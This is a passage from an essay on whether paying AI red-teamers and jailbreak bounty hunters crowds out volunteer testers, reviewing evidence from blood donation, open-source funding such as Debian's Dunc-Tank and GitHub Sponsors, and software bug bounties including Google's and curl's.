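Canadian opponents of paid plasma tend to cite safety. The Canadian Health Coalition's *Unpaid plasma and blood donations* notes that transfusions infected more than 1,000 Canadians with HIV and 28,000 with hepatitis C in the 1980s. In 1997, a public inquiry recommended that donors not be paid, and also found that the authorities had failed to screen donors and test donations properly. Since then, manufacturers have adopted treatments that destroy viruses in plasma, so a dangerous donation is less likely to reach a patient. A developer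 that can reliably check reports is similarly protected against bad ones, though the checking takes longer.

### How far testing resembles giving blood

Blood donors mostly act from duty, concern for others or a wish to be seen as generous, so studies of blood donation can show how payment affects those motives, but not how it affects enjoyment. A hobbyist who tricks chatbots for fun has more in common with Deci's puzzle-solvers than with a blood donor, so the good results from Switzerland and Ohio should not reassure a company that worries about losing such people. Those results are more relevant to testers who want to warn the public.

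Payment can increase testing more than it can increase blood donation. Swedish blood services ask donors to give three or four times a year, and giving far more often would be unsafe, so rewards work mainly by getting more people to donate. But a contract can raise one person's testing from two hours a week to forty, which makes the price effect much larger and premise 3 harder to satisfy.

The rewards in the blood experiments were also small, between $3 and $15 in Niza and colleagues' review. If small payments are more likely than large ones to crowd out volunteers, as *Pay Enough* suggests, these trials were a good test for crowding out, and most of them did not find it. For a beginner with one chance in 10,000 of winning, a $50,000 bounty is worth a similar amount, $5 on average. But everyone who comes to a rewarded blood drive gets the gift card, while most people who enter a jailbreak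 contest get nothing. No study of blood donation shows how volunteers feel after they have tried for a payment and failed.

One healthy donor can usually replace another with the same blood type, but testers are much less interchangeable. If a bounty brings in 50 beginners and drives away the one person who invents new kinds of attack, the public may learn less even though the number of testers rises. The blood studies count donations, and a similar count of testers would make this bounty look like a success.

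Displacement is the effect most likely to apply to safety testing as well, because it doesn't depend on why people volunteer. Testers have limited free time, just as donors have limited blood to give. Displacement may do more harm in AI, though, because a non-disclosure agreement can keep a tester's finding from every developer but one, while donated blood can still be sent to a hospital in another town.

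## Evidence from open-source software

Anyone may read, use and change open-source code, and volunteers often review the work of colleagues whose employers pay them to write it. If paying some people discourages others, as premise 4 holds, the effect should be easier to see here than among blood donors, who have little to do with one another. Open-source work is also more like AI testing than giving blood is, because it takes skill and many people do it for fun.

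### What developers say about pay and enjoyment

Lakhani and Wolf (2003), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source projects. About 40% were paid for their work on a project, and they worked more hours than the volunteers. Yet the strongest influence on effort was enjoyment, which Lakhani and Wolf measured by how creative people felt while working.

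Roberts, Hann and Slaughter (2006), in *Understanding the Motivations, Participation, and Performance of Open Source Software Developers*, surveyed developers on the Apache projects, best known for their web server. They asked developers how many hours a week they were paid to work on Apache, and to rate the importance of various reasons for contributing from 1 to 5. The 288 developers in the main sample averaged 3.3 paid hours a week. They rated fun about 4 out of 5, and those with more paid hours rated it no lower (the correlation was only 0.08). Three similar questions, about achievement and using one's skills, gave much the same result.

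Roberts and colleagues found that paid Apache developers contributed more than average, but that those who enjoyed the work most did not. This conflicts with Lakhani and Wolf's result, perhaps because Roberts and colleagues counted contributions in the project's archives, while Lakhani and Wolf relied on developers' own reports. People who care about a project may overestimate how much they do for it.

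Contributors' motives can also change over time. *The Shifting Sands of Motivation* (Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 242 contributors and found that people who had started for extrinsic reasons often later contributed for intrinsic ones. Experienced contributors often moved towards altruism, and novices towards fun, learning, companionship and career. Someone who joins a project for the money may therefore stay after the payments stop.

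The largest summary of this research also found no sign that pay reduces enjoyment. *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software* (Omidmand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combined 41 studies of open-source projects and similar communities. In the 11 samples that covered both money and enjoyment, people who received or wanted money enjoyed the work slightly more than others did (correlation 0.21).

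Selective hiring could produce this pattern even if pay reduced enjoyment. Suppose volunteers rate their enjoyment at 6 out of 10 on average, and companies hire only people who rate it at 9. If a salary then lowers their enjoyment to 8, paid developers will still report enjoying the work more than volunteers do. Omidmand and Nosratabadi accept that their data can't rule this out, and recommend following the same people, starting before they are paid.

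The type of payment also mattered. The link between money and effort was much stronger in open-source software (0.32) than in the other settings (0.05), which included prize contests. Omidmand and Nosratabadi suggest that a salary gives people time to contribute, whereas a prize rewards only the winners. An AI bounty resembles a prize in this respect, so the good results for salaried developers may not apply to it.

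None of these surveys is a good test of premise 4, because a volunteer who left when a colleague got a salary is unlikely to have been surveyed. Others may never have joined for the same reason. Belenzon and Schankerman (2008), in *Motivation and Sorting in Open Source Software Innovation*, found that developers choose projects partly by whether a company sponsors them. Volunteers in a sponsored project may therefore be the ones who mind company money least.

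### Dunc-Tank

In September 2006, several leading members of Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, set up a fund called Dunc-Tank. They wanted to pay Debian's two release managers, who coordinate each new version, to work full-time on version 4.0, known as "etch". Steve Langasek would work in October and Andreas Barth in November, and the release was due on 4 December, according to LWN's *Announcement of Dunc-Tank.org* (2006). The fund's donation page listed $6,000 for each of them.

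Dunc-Tank was formally separate from Debian, but its board included Debian's elected leader, Anthony Towns, and his deputy. Debian's weekly newsletter (2006) reported that several developers had raised concerns before the plan became public. One developer, Lucas Nussbaum, cited research showing that paying volunteers sometimes reduces overall participation. Raphaël Hertzog of Dunc-Tank replied that many Debian developers work harder when they see the project moving, according to *Proposal to Fund Debian Sparks Debate*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. Opponents set up a satirical website, Dunc-Bank, and proposed a motion to remove Towns as leader over a conflict of interest, which failed.

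That October, 17 people, most of them Debian developers, published their objections in *Position Statement to the Dunc-Tanc "experiment"* (Jaspert, Schmehl and colleagues, 2006). They said they trusted Langasek and Barth and did not blame them, but asked why the fund had chosen release managers when other jobs were just as important. They also complained that two people would receive money for directing work that nearly 1,000 other developers would do for free. The organisers had described the payments as living expenses, below what the two could earn elsewhere, but the signatories thought $6,000 was too much for living expenses.

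The signatories did not object to pay in general. Companies had employed people to work on Debian for years, and LWN's *Debian + Dunc-Tank.org = dissent* (2006) noted that other developers mostly encouraged these employees and sometimes envied them. Jaspert and colleagues explained that a company usually pays for improvements it needs itself. Dunc-Tank, by contrast, made some members of Debian the employers of others.

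The signatories wrote that the plan had already done serious damage: some people had left, others had given up the software packages they looked after, administrators were doing less security work, and Debian's newsletter no longer came out every week. They conceded that some of these things happen anyway, but blamed Dunc-Tank for all of them.

Barth partly agreed, writing that some people who used to do good work had drastically reduced their involvement before his paid month began. His account is stronger evidence than the statement because Dunc-Tank paid him, so he had little reason to exaggerate the harm.

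The money did buy extra work. While paid, Barth could fix a couple of bugs a day, though he neglected other duties. In his spare time, one bug had taken him several days. In an interview with Tay (2007), Towns said the number of bugs serious enough to delay the release fell from about 200 to 100 while Langasek worked full-time, and from about 100 to 75 or 50 during Barth's month. Other developers were fixing bugs too, so the two managers weren't responsible for the whole fall.

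Debian still missed its release date. It did not begin the general freeze, the last major step before a release, until 11 December, and etch came out in April 2007. Some opponents called the experiment a failure, but Towns denied that the date had ever been the measure of success. Byfield, in *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash*, pointed out that Debian had often missed deadlines before. He also reported a journalist's claim that unhappy developers had sabotaged the release. Barth said the claim did not reflect what he had written.

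We can't tell from this one case whether etch would have come out sooner without the payments. Nobody recorded how many hours the unhappy developers withdrew, or whether they came back. Some may have lost interest, while others may have stopped work in protest, planning to return once the dispute ended. The argument also took up time that people could have spent on the release.

But the episode shows that premise 4 can hold. Some volunteers who had not been offered money did less because of a plan to pay others. Their complaints were mostly about who chose the recipients and who would be in charge, and many had worked happily beside company employees for years.

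### A bounty that excluded Python's maintainers

Unlike the Debian case, a recent study of Python, a popular programming language, has a comparison group. In November 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and HackerOne started the Internet Bug Bounty, which paid outsiders $500 to $5,000 for being the first to report a security flaw in Python. The maintainers, who look after Python's code, could not claim the money because they judged the reports. *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers* (Zhou, Hui and Kwon, 2026) compares the number of reports that Python's maintainers filed from January 2012 to December 2019 with the number filed by the maintainers of Java, another popular language, which the bounty did not cover.

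| Average reports per maintainer each month | Before the bounty | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| Python: bugs | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Python: proposed improvements | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Java: bugs | 1.52 | 1.45 |
| Java: proposed improvements | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Zhou and colleagues then matched 75 Python maintainers with 75 Java maintainers who had similar records before the bounty. After the bounty began, the Python maintainers filed 48% fewer bug reports than the Java group. They also proposed 38% fewer improvements, although the bounty had never paid for those. The quality of their reports did not change noticeably.

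In the study, outsiders filed many more bug reports, almost enough to make up for those the maintainers no longer filed. But the outsiders proposed only slightly more improvements, so the total number of proposals fell. Premise 5, that paid work does not replace what is lost, therefore held for improvements but not for the number of bug reports.

Zhou and colleagues doubt that the maintainers lost interest. They think that bugs became harder to find as outsiders reported more of them, so the maintainers spent less time exploring the code and had fewer ideas for improving it. Thirteen of the 92 maintainers answered a survey about this, and none denied that reporting bugs helped them propose improvements. If this explanation is right, the bounty made Python safer, but Python also lost some useful ideas.

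The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. After the bounty began, maintainers filed fewer bug reports that mentioned an automated tool that regularly tests Python, which suggests that the tool was finding fewer errors. But maintainers write these reports themselves, so they may just have become less willing to do so. A general loss of interest in Python is unlikely, because the maintainers who still followed new reports also cut back. They could still have felt that there was little point in looking for bugs that strangers were being paid to find.

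It is also surprising that bug reports of all kinds fell so much after the introduction of a bounty that covered only security flaws. Python and Java may have differed in other ways after 2013, though Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they compared the Python maintainers with maintainers of add-on Python libraries. The Python bounty ended in September 2021, after the period they studied, so the results can't show whether the maintainers returned to their earlier behavior. Employers may also have paid some maintainers for their time, so the study is about people who could not claim a reward, who were not necessarily all volunteers.

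AI testing could have the same problem. If paid testers find the easy jailbreaks and the developer fixes them, a hobbyist will find fewer in an evening, even if she enjoys the search as much as ever. She may also come up with fewer ideas about how the model works, and those ideas could have been more useful than the jailbreaks.

### Sponsorship and donations

GitHub, the largest site for open-source projects, has let people give money to individual developers through its Sponsors programme since May 2019. In *$100 million for open source*, GitHub reported that the programme had paid out more than $100 million. By March 2026, 49,148 users could receive sponsorship, over three times as many as in June 2022, according to *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026).

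*GitHub Sponsors* (2022) found that sponsored developers are more active than those who ask for sponsorship and get none, but they may have attracted sponsors because they were already active. To separate cause from effect, Conti, Gupta and colleagues followed developers month by month in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (2023), comparing 14,892 users who had signed up to receive sponsorship with 87,310 randomly chosen users who had not.

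NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators* (2024) reported that, after the programme began, developers who signed up started about 54% more new projects than the comparison group. But once they received their first sponsorship, they started 16% fewer new projects and took part less in community work, though they changed code as often as before. If both percentages applied to the same developer, she would still start about 29% more projects than she did originally.

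Conti and colleagues suggest that the money crowded out the developers' intrinsic motivation. Developers may instead have worked unusually hard to attract a sponsor and relaxed once they had one. Conti and colleagues compare the early increase to the effort young academics make before getting tenure. Some developers also promised sponsors faster support or an hour's advice, which would leave less time for new projects.

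The amount of money seemed to make little difference. At first, GitHub doubled what developers received, up to an extra $5,000 in their first year. Conti and colleagues found no clear change in developers' work when the doubling ended, even though this roughly halved what some of them received. We would expect this result if being paid at all changes a person's motives and the amount matters little.

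In *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, Medappa, Tunc and Li also tracked the same developers on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions for free. Sponsorship led developers to do more maintenance on GitHub, such as reviewing other people's changes, but didn't change how much new code they proposed. They posted fewer questions and answers on Stack Overflow. This could be displacement, as when Ohio blood donors left drives that offered no reward. But among the developers most involved in open source, sponsorship also reduced their creative work on GitHub, which is harder to explain as displacement.

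Both studies measured the work of people who received or sought money, but not how their unsponsored colleagues reacted. Conti and colleagues' comparison group doesn't show this either, because the researchers assumed that the programme had not affected it. If the programme had discouraged people in that group, part of the 54% would come from their doing less. That part is probably small, because users chosen at random from the whole site would rarely work beside someone with a sponsor.

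A 2026 study found less encouraging results for people paid through Open Collective, a platform where projects collect donations and publish their spending. *An Analysis of Funding and Its Impact on Development Activities* (Kimura, Nourry and Higo) compared the GitHub records of 456 recipients in the year before and the year after their first payment. About 57% made fewer changes to the code after the payment than before it, while 31% made more. Only 3.5% started contributing after they were paid, so the money mostly went to existing contributors.

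Kimura and colleagues do not claim that payment caused the decline. Projects tended to join the platform when they were unusually busy, so some slowdown afterward would be normal. Projects that spent the largest share of their money on development did best. Their activity grew by 6%, while activity fell by 18% in the third of projects that spent the smallest share. These totals include both paid and unpaid work. They suggest that payment did not drive away large numbers of volunteers, but healthy projects may simply have had more money to spend on development.

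### When companies send their own staff

An employee who joins a volunteer project can change how the project works as well as how much gets done. The *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* found that company involvement can either reduce or increase the number of new volunteers, and it gives one possible reason for tension. Paid developers from the same company tend to support each other and discuss their work internally. Volunteers may then hear about a decision only after it is settled.

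In the Rust project, employees who contributed only occasionally concentrated more on new features than volunteers did. Zhang suggests that core volunteers may take this as a sign that companies don't care about the project as a whole. A volunteer may well have to maintain each new feature after the employee has moved on. The Rust study did not test whether volunteers left because of the employees.

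*A Motivation-Hygiene Model of Open Source Software Code Contribution and Growth* also covers both paid and unpaid developers, with a sample of 564 in 431 GitHub projects. Over six months, developers contributed more, and increased their contributions faster, when their values matched the project's. This effect differed in strength between the two groups. A company that changes a project's aims could therefore affect how much volunteers contribute even if nobody's pay changes, though the study did not test this directly.

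### Paid reviews and answers

Websites that depend on unpaid reviews and answers have also tried rewards. Zhou and colleagues list nine earlier journal articles about rewards on such sites, none of which measured the effect on people who could not get the reward. Most examined whether the reward worked on the people who received it. Some also examined recipients' other activities, and on question-and-answer sites, rewards for one activity led people to do more of other, unrewarded ones. Medappa and colleagues found the opposite on Stack Overflow, where the money came from a different site and rewarded different work.

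A 2022 study by Mishra and co-authors, which Zhou and colleagues cite, suggests that people write more reviews after seeing reviews that others were rewarded for writing. The effect on unpaid people was therefore positive for reviews and negative for Python bugs.

One likely reason is that a hundred people can review the same restaurant and each review may still be useful, but only one person can be the first to report a bug, so a paid bug hunter leaves less for volunteers to find. Paid reviewers leave other people as much to write about as before, and may even give them the idea of writing. A bounty for the first universal jailbreak is more like the Python bounty. A programme that asks many people to describe how a chatbot treats them is more like a review site, so paying participants should crowd out less volunteer work.

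### When unpaid contributors stay

Debian's volunteers accepted colleagues who were paid by companies but objected when their own leaders chose two people to pay. An AI company that picks testers privately from an online community could cause similar resentment, especially if it asks the others to keep helping for free. Published criteria and open applications might reduce that resentment. But fair rules would not always be enough. Python's maintainers filed fewer reports even though they were excluded for a good reason.

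Volunteers also seem to care about keeping control of their work. They have more reason to stay if a company joins as a collaborator than if it decides what everyone should do. Most AI bounties let hobbyists test whatever they like, so they threaten that control less than Dunc-Tank did. The risk is greater when a volunteer community takes a developer's money and lets the developer set its priorities.

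Openness probably matters as well. Belenzon and Schankerman found that developers choose projects partly by their licence, which sets out how other people may use the code. In open-source projects, volunteers can use and improve whatever their paid colleagues write, and they can usually check a public bug list before spending a weekend on a problem. A hobbyist who tests an AI model has no such list if the paid testers have signed non-disclosure agreements, and could work on a jailbreak that someone has already sold to the developer.

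## Evidence from software bug bounties

For years, people who found security flaws in commercial software told the manufacturer and usually got nothing for it. Netscape, an early browser company, pioneered paying for such reports in 1995, according to *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), but most large software companies did not follow until after 2009. This shift is the closest precedent for AI testing, because outsiders with similar skills did much the same work first without pay and then with it.

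### "No More Free Bugs"

When researchers reported flaws for free, some companies fixed the flaw and credited the finder, while others ignored the report or threatened to sue. In March 2009, at the CanSecWest security conference in Vancouver, the researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced a campaign called "No More Free Bugs" and said they would stop reporting flaws to software companies for free. Miller had just won $5,000 and a laptop in the conference's hacking contest by breaking into a Mac through Apple's Safari browser. He had found the flaw the year before and saved it for the contest instead of telling Apple.

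Miller argued that flaws had a market value, so it made no sense to work hard to find one and then give it away. Security firms had already been buying flaws from researchers for several years. The campaign therefore looks like a case of researchers coming to see their reports as something to sell rather than a favour. It gives premise 4 some support, since Apple lost free reports partly because other organisations were paying for them.

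The campaigners also objected, regardless of those buyers, that software companies paid employees and consultants to find flaws but expected outsiders to do the same work for free. A researcher who resents this will probably report more if the company starts to pay. These three withdrew because companies would not pay, which is the opposite of the usual worry that payment drives volunteers away. They were well-known professionals, and nobody counted how many others followed them.

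Google began paying for reports of security flaws in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, in January 2010. Facebook started paying for reports in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013. The best evidence on crowding out would be the number of unpaid reports each company received before and after it began paying, but the main studies of bounties use data from programmes that already paid.

### What a larger bounty brings in

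Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated how bounty size affects the number of valid reports. They used HackerOne's records of paid programmes between August 2014 and January 2020, which included more than 50,000 valid reports. At a typical programme the elasticity (the percentage change in reports divided by the percentage change in the bounty) was between 0.1 and 0.2, so a 10% larger bounty brought in only 1 to 2% more valid reports.

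Suppose a company pays $400 for each of 100 valid reports a year, or $40,000. If it doubles the bounty to $800 and the elasticity is between 0.1 and 0.2, it will receive 107 to 115 reports and pay $85,600 to $92,000. Each extra report costs it roughly $3,500 to $6,500, because it also pays double for the 100 reports it would have received anyway.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that bug hunters care mostly about things other than money, such as experience, reputation or helping others. The low elasticity could also arise because flaws are hard to find, so a hunter who works twice as long may not find twice as many. Sridhar and Ng also had no data on how serious each flaw was, and they think this probably made their estimate too low. Ng worked for HackerOne, which makes money from bounties, although a low elasticity would not obviously help its business.

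The estimate is mixed evidence on premise 3. Larger bounties brought in more reports, so on average they did not reduce the work by weakening people's motives. But the price effect was so small that losing a few volunteers could cancel it. The estimate also doesn't cover what happens when a company first offers money, because a rise from nothing to $400 is an infinite percentage increase and so has no elasticity. The theories of crowding out predict the most harm at this first step.

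*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study by researchers who were all at Google, examined a clearer event. In July 2024, Google raised its maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010 and left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. The study compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The number of flaws that outsiders found rose from about 37 a month to about 50. The average payment rose by a much larger percentage, which gave an elasticity of 0.21, close to the HackerOne estimate.

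For flaws in the most sensitive services, the elasticity was 7.2. Outsiders found six of these flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it. The figure is very uncertain because there were so few flaws (plausible values run from about 2 to 32), but even the lowest plausible value is ten times the overall estimate. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers were already finding most of the easy flaws, so extra money could do little except direct them towards the hard ones. Researchers who had taken part before the change found more top-tier flaws after it. The number of newcomers hardly grew, but a few of them were unusually productive.

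Google's figures show no sign that the higher rewards drew people away from its lower-paid work. Outsiders did not find fewer flaws in the least sensitive services. In two other Google programmes whose published rewards had not changed, they found 16.5 flaws a month after July 2024, compared with 14.9 before. But Wang and colleagues did not measure reports to other companies. They point out that no other large programme raised its rewards at that time, so Google could have drawn some of its new researchers from rivals.

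### Researchers who move to new programmes

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) looked for that kind of movement in public HackerOne programmes. It found that a newly launched programme draws researchers away from older ones, because its easy flaws have not yet been found. The chance of finding a flaw falls roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so after ten months it is about 40% of what it was after one month. Rewards for the remaining flaws are higher on average, but not high enough to keep every researcher.

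Sridhar and Ng object that causation may run the other way, because companies may join HackerOne when they see that existing programmes are doing well. They tried to remove this problem by predicting the number of new programmes from the number of publicly reported data breaches, which scare companies into starting programmes. They then found no statistically significant effect of new programmes on old ones.

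Sridhar and Ng's data are consistent with new programmes drawing a substantial number of researchers away from existing ones, or none. In their simplest analysis, each new programme on the platform was associated with 0.04 fewer valid reports a month at an existing one. In the corrected analysis, the estimated loss was 0.07, but this was so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a loss of 0.22 to a gain of 0.09. The typical programme received only four valid reports a month, so several new programmes a month could noticeably reduce that number.

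All these programmes offered money. If bounty hunters will leave one paying company for another whose flaws are easier to find, they have even less reason to stay with a project that pays nothing, unless they care about it for some other reason.

### Who finds the flaws

Some researchers care about one particular product. In *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (2017), Hata, Guo and Babar examined the histories of 82 programmes and 2,504 contributors and surveyed some of the contributors. They found that people who contributed to a specific project had different motives from people who moved between projects. A new bounty elsewhere should mostly attract people who move between projects. An AI company could start estimating how many volunteers it might lose by finding out which of its reporters also test other companies' models.

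At the time of Sridhar and Ng's study, the top 7% of HackerOne's researchers produced nearly 40% of valid reports. An MIT study of 61 HackerOne programmes and one at Facebook also found that a small group of top researchers submitted the most and best reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security*.

Still, 93% of researchers produced the other 60%, and the elite can't simply replace them. Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, apparently because each has particular skills and habits. In their data, doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the number of flaws found. If AI testing works the same way, losing 50 occasional volunteers could leave more flaws undiscovered than one would expect from the few hours they work, even if a company hired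 the best tester among them full-time.

Paid outsiders can at least find different flaws from those a company's own staff find. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied Chromium and Firefox in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* and found that outside hunters, internal teams and real attackers discovered significantly different types of flaws. This supports hiring outsiders, but it doesn't show whether paid outsiders find what unpaid ones would have found, the question in premise 5.

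In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 bug hunters to list what mattered to them, then had 159 rate each item and interviewed 24. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits. Reputation was among the least important, which conflicts with Sridhar and Ng's explanation of the low elasticity they found. The most serious problems were poor communication, such as companies that didn't reply, and disputes over reports.

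People who disliked working for bounties, or had quit because of them, were unlikely to answer such a survey. It can show that many people still enjoy learning when they are paid, but not how many enjoyed the work more when it was unpaid. It also suggests that leaving emails unanswered can drive away both kinds of contributors, which is easy to overlook.

### Bounties as insecure work

In *Bounty Everything* (2022), a report for the research institute Data & Society based partly on interviews with hackers, Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens raise a different objection to bounties. They argue that companies use workers with no job security to fix insecure software. Companies pay hunters by the piece and decide whether each report counts and what it is worth. If two hunters find the same flaw, usually only the first to report it is paid.

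Wang and colleagues found that the vast majority of newcomers to Google's bug bounty programme never found a flaw that led to a fix. They were not paid for their hours, although they may have started out hoping for a large reward. Counting only the successful reports as the programme's output therefore leaves out a lot of unpaid work.

One reply is that most hunters don't depend on the income. According to Sridhar and Ng, the vast majority worked part-time and 27% were full-time students, who valued choosing their own hours. A contract with fixed hours would have excluded many of them. It also isn't obvious that a hunter is worse off with a bounty than under the older custom of reporting for free. Ellis and Stevens could answer that an arrangement can suit students and still treat hunters badly if they live on the income.

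Another response is to hire people directly. The MIT study led by Ellis found that many organisations might do better with professional testers or in-house researchers. It also proposed ways to keep the best hunters in bounty programmes, including grants that pay hunters even when they find nothing. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) objected that a bounty with such terms is hardly different from hiring a consultancy. Trail of Bits is a consultancy, so it benefits if companies agree. *On Bounties and Boffins* also noted that newcomers can't build a reputation if every programme requires an invitation.

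Ellis and Stevens are mainly concerned with fairness, and a bounty could be unfair without reducing the amount of testing. But a hunter who loses a $5,000 reward over a technicality may feel cheated and refuse to help that company again, with or without pay. Someone who had offered the report for free would have had less to dispute.

### Unpaid reporting beside bounties

If bounties made unpaid reporting seem foolish, it should have declined as bounties spread. The US Defense Department is a large counterexample. In 2016 it ran Hack the Pentagon, a bounty that lasted under a month, attracted more than 1,400 people and paid for 138 valid flaws. That November it opened a disclosure programme that offers legal permission to test its public websites but no money. Although the department repeatedly offered bounties for particular systems over the following years, its Cyber Crime Center announced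 in March 2024 that the unpaid programme had processed its 50,000th report.

The total includes invalid and duplicate reports, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the bounties. People also test military websites for reasons that don't apply to a chatbot, including patriotism and the wish to mention the Pentagon on a CV. Even so, the programme makes it hard to argue that people generally stop reporting for free once they know the same organisation sometimes pays.

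Legal risk may discourage volunteers more than seeing others get paid does. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 of HackerOne's top researchers, nearly a quarter of whom had not reported a flaw they found because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Those researchers had already found the flaws, and offering a legal safe harbour costs a company very little compared with paying a bounty.

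### How curl stopped paying

The bug bounty for curl, a free tool for moving data over the internet, is the best-documented case of a bounty ending. Phones, cars and other devices contain perhaps 30 billion copies of curl. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, publishes figures and weekly notes on the security reports the project receives.

The project began its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. The Internet Bug Bounty, the fund that paid for flaws in Python, later took over the cost. Rewards were roughly $500 for a minor flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a serious one, according to *curl bug-bounty stats*. Of the first 477 reports, the team confirmed 73 (about 15%) as security flaws. In an earlier post, Stenberg described "luck seekers" who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found. At that time, the team could dismiss such reports quickly.

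AI chatbots made bad bug reports look convincing. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a May 2025 report of an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. The report included output from a debugging tool, but the output was fake and the function the report described did not exist. Stenberg wasted far too much time on it. He tried asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after a few reports people stopped admitting it. He banned some reporters, but they could open new accounts. He then tried public shaming, which helped only a little.

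The share of reports confirmed as real flaws fell below 5% during 2025. Stenberg announced the end of the bounty in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). It closed on 31 January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. He hoped to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports, and believed the best researchers would still report real flaws. He also moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

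| Period | Reward | Where people reported | Number of reports | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 477 reports, from April 2019 | Yes | HackerOne | About 6 a month | 15.4% |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3 to 4 a week in the months before September | Below 5% |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Fewer than before | Too few to judge |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | One every 20 hours | 15 to 16% |
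| Late May 2026 | No | HackerOne | More than one a day | Not stated |
| Late October 2026 | No | HackerOne | About 10 a day for several days | Not stated |

The 2025 figure comes from Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), and the October figure comes from his regular email, *Daniel's week*, of 24 October 2026.

Reports did fall at first. In *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg was unsure whether this was due to the end of rewards or the change of platform. Curl was already receiving junk reports at the new address, along with a report of a real flaw, more than two decades old, whose finder was not paid. GitHub lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards. As of *Daniel's week* of 13 March, no reporter had asked about money.

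Reports then picked up again. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), posted on 22 April, Stenberg wrote that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the confirmed share had returned to the 2024 level or slightly above it. Many of the unconfirmed reports identified ordinary bugs. In 2025, the team had confirmed at most about one report every five weeks. *Daniel's week* of 18 April put the rate of incoming reports at one every 20 hours, which implies that the team was now confirming more than one a week, all of them unpaid.

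People also kept reporting valuable findings. In October, curl released a version early because of one report of a serious flaw, only the third that severe since 2021 (Stenberg, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026). The report would have earned its finder almost $5,000 under the old rules.

### Why the curl figures can't isolate the effect of money

AI tools for finding flaws became much better during the same months, and almost every report to curl now involves them, so ending the bounty may not be what improved the reports. When a reader asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that he told colleagues the same on LinkedIn and added that HackerOne had done nothing new that could explain the improvement.

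Evidence from other projects supports this explanation. People from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they were also seeing more and better reports, and not all of those projects had ended a bounty in February. The poll was informal, and maintainers overwhelmed by reports had more reason to answer it.

The earlier junk reports also had more than one cause. Stenberg suspected that money was a large part of the explanation, because every reporter seemed to be aiming for the top reward of $10,000. But money was not enough to cause a flood, since HackerOne's figures showed no meaningful rise in reports over the same year at other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node. A flood could also happen without money. After Stenberg's conference talk in February, one listener said that reports to their project had risen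 by 600% although it had never paid anyone.

The dip in February is also hard to interpret, because some people may have stopped for lack of a reward and others may not have found the new address. A fair test would compare curl with several similar projects that kept paying on the same platform over the same months. It would also need a consistent standard for confirming flaws, but Stenberg wrote in October that he intended to reject more reports of flaws that hurt nobody.

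The case does show that, with 2026 tools, a widely used project can receive plenty of valid reports without paying for them. When Miller complained in 2009, finding a flaw took a lot of skilled labour, and a bounty compensated people for it. If a model can do most of the search in an afternoon, public credit for finding a flaw in famous software may be reward enough. Some reporters probably also work for companies that sell AI security tools and welcome the publicity, so their employers may be paying for reports that curl gets for free.

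The totals are much less informative about motivation. Deci's theory predicts that people who had looked for flaws in curl for money would be less willing to do so for free afterwards than if they had never been paid. To test this, a researcher would have to check whether the people who earned bounties before 2026 kept reporting flaws. Reports from newcomers with better tools could keep the totals up even if all of those people had stopped.

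### Too many reports, or too little motivation

Curl's reviewers were overloaded both in 2025, when the project paid for valid reports and most were junk, and in 2026, when it paid for nothing and most were accurate. Removing payment did not end the overload because reports had become easy to produce but not to check. Stenberg estimates that each takes hours or days to assess, and better reports take longer. If the average is three hours, six reports a month take 18 hours a month, while ten a day take 30 hours a day, or nearly four people working full-time. The security team had seven members in 2025, who also had to write software.

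Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that by late May his wife was worried about his working hours. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, except those from customers with support contracts (Stenberg, *curl summer of bliss*, 2026). Within days the maintainers felt relieved. They went back to features they had neglected, and Stenberg wrote that the break had reminded them how much fun open-source work was.

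Overload had therefore been spoiling the checkers' enjoyment of the work, even though neither they nor the reporters were paid. This loss is easy to confuse with motivational crowding out, but it affected the checkers rather than the reporters, and it ended soon after the work did. Someone who has come to see a hobby as a badly paid job would not recover just because the queue got shorter.

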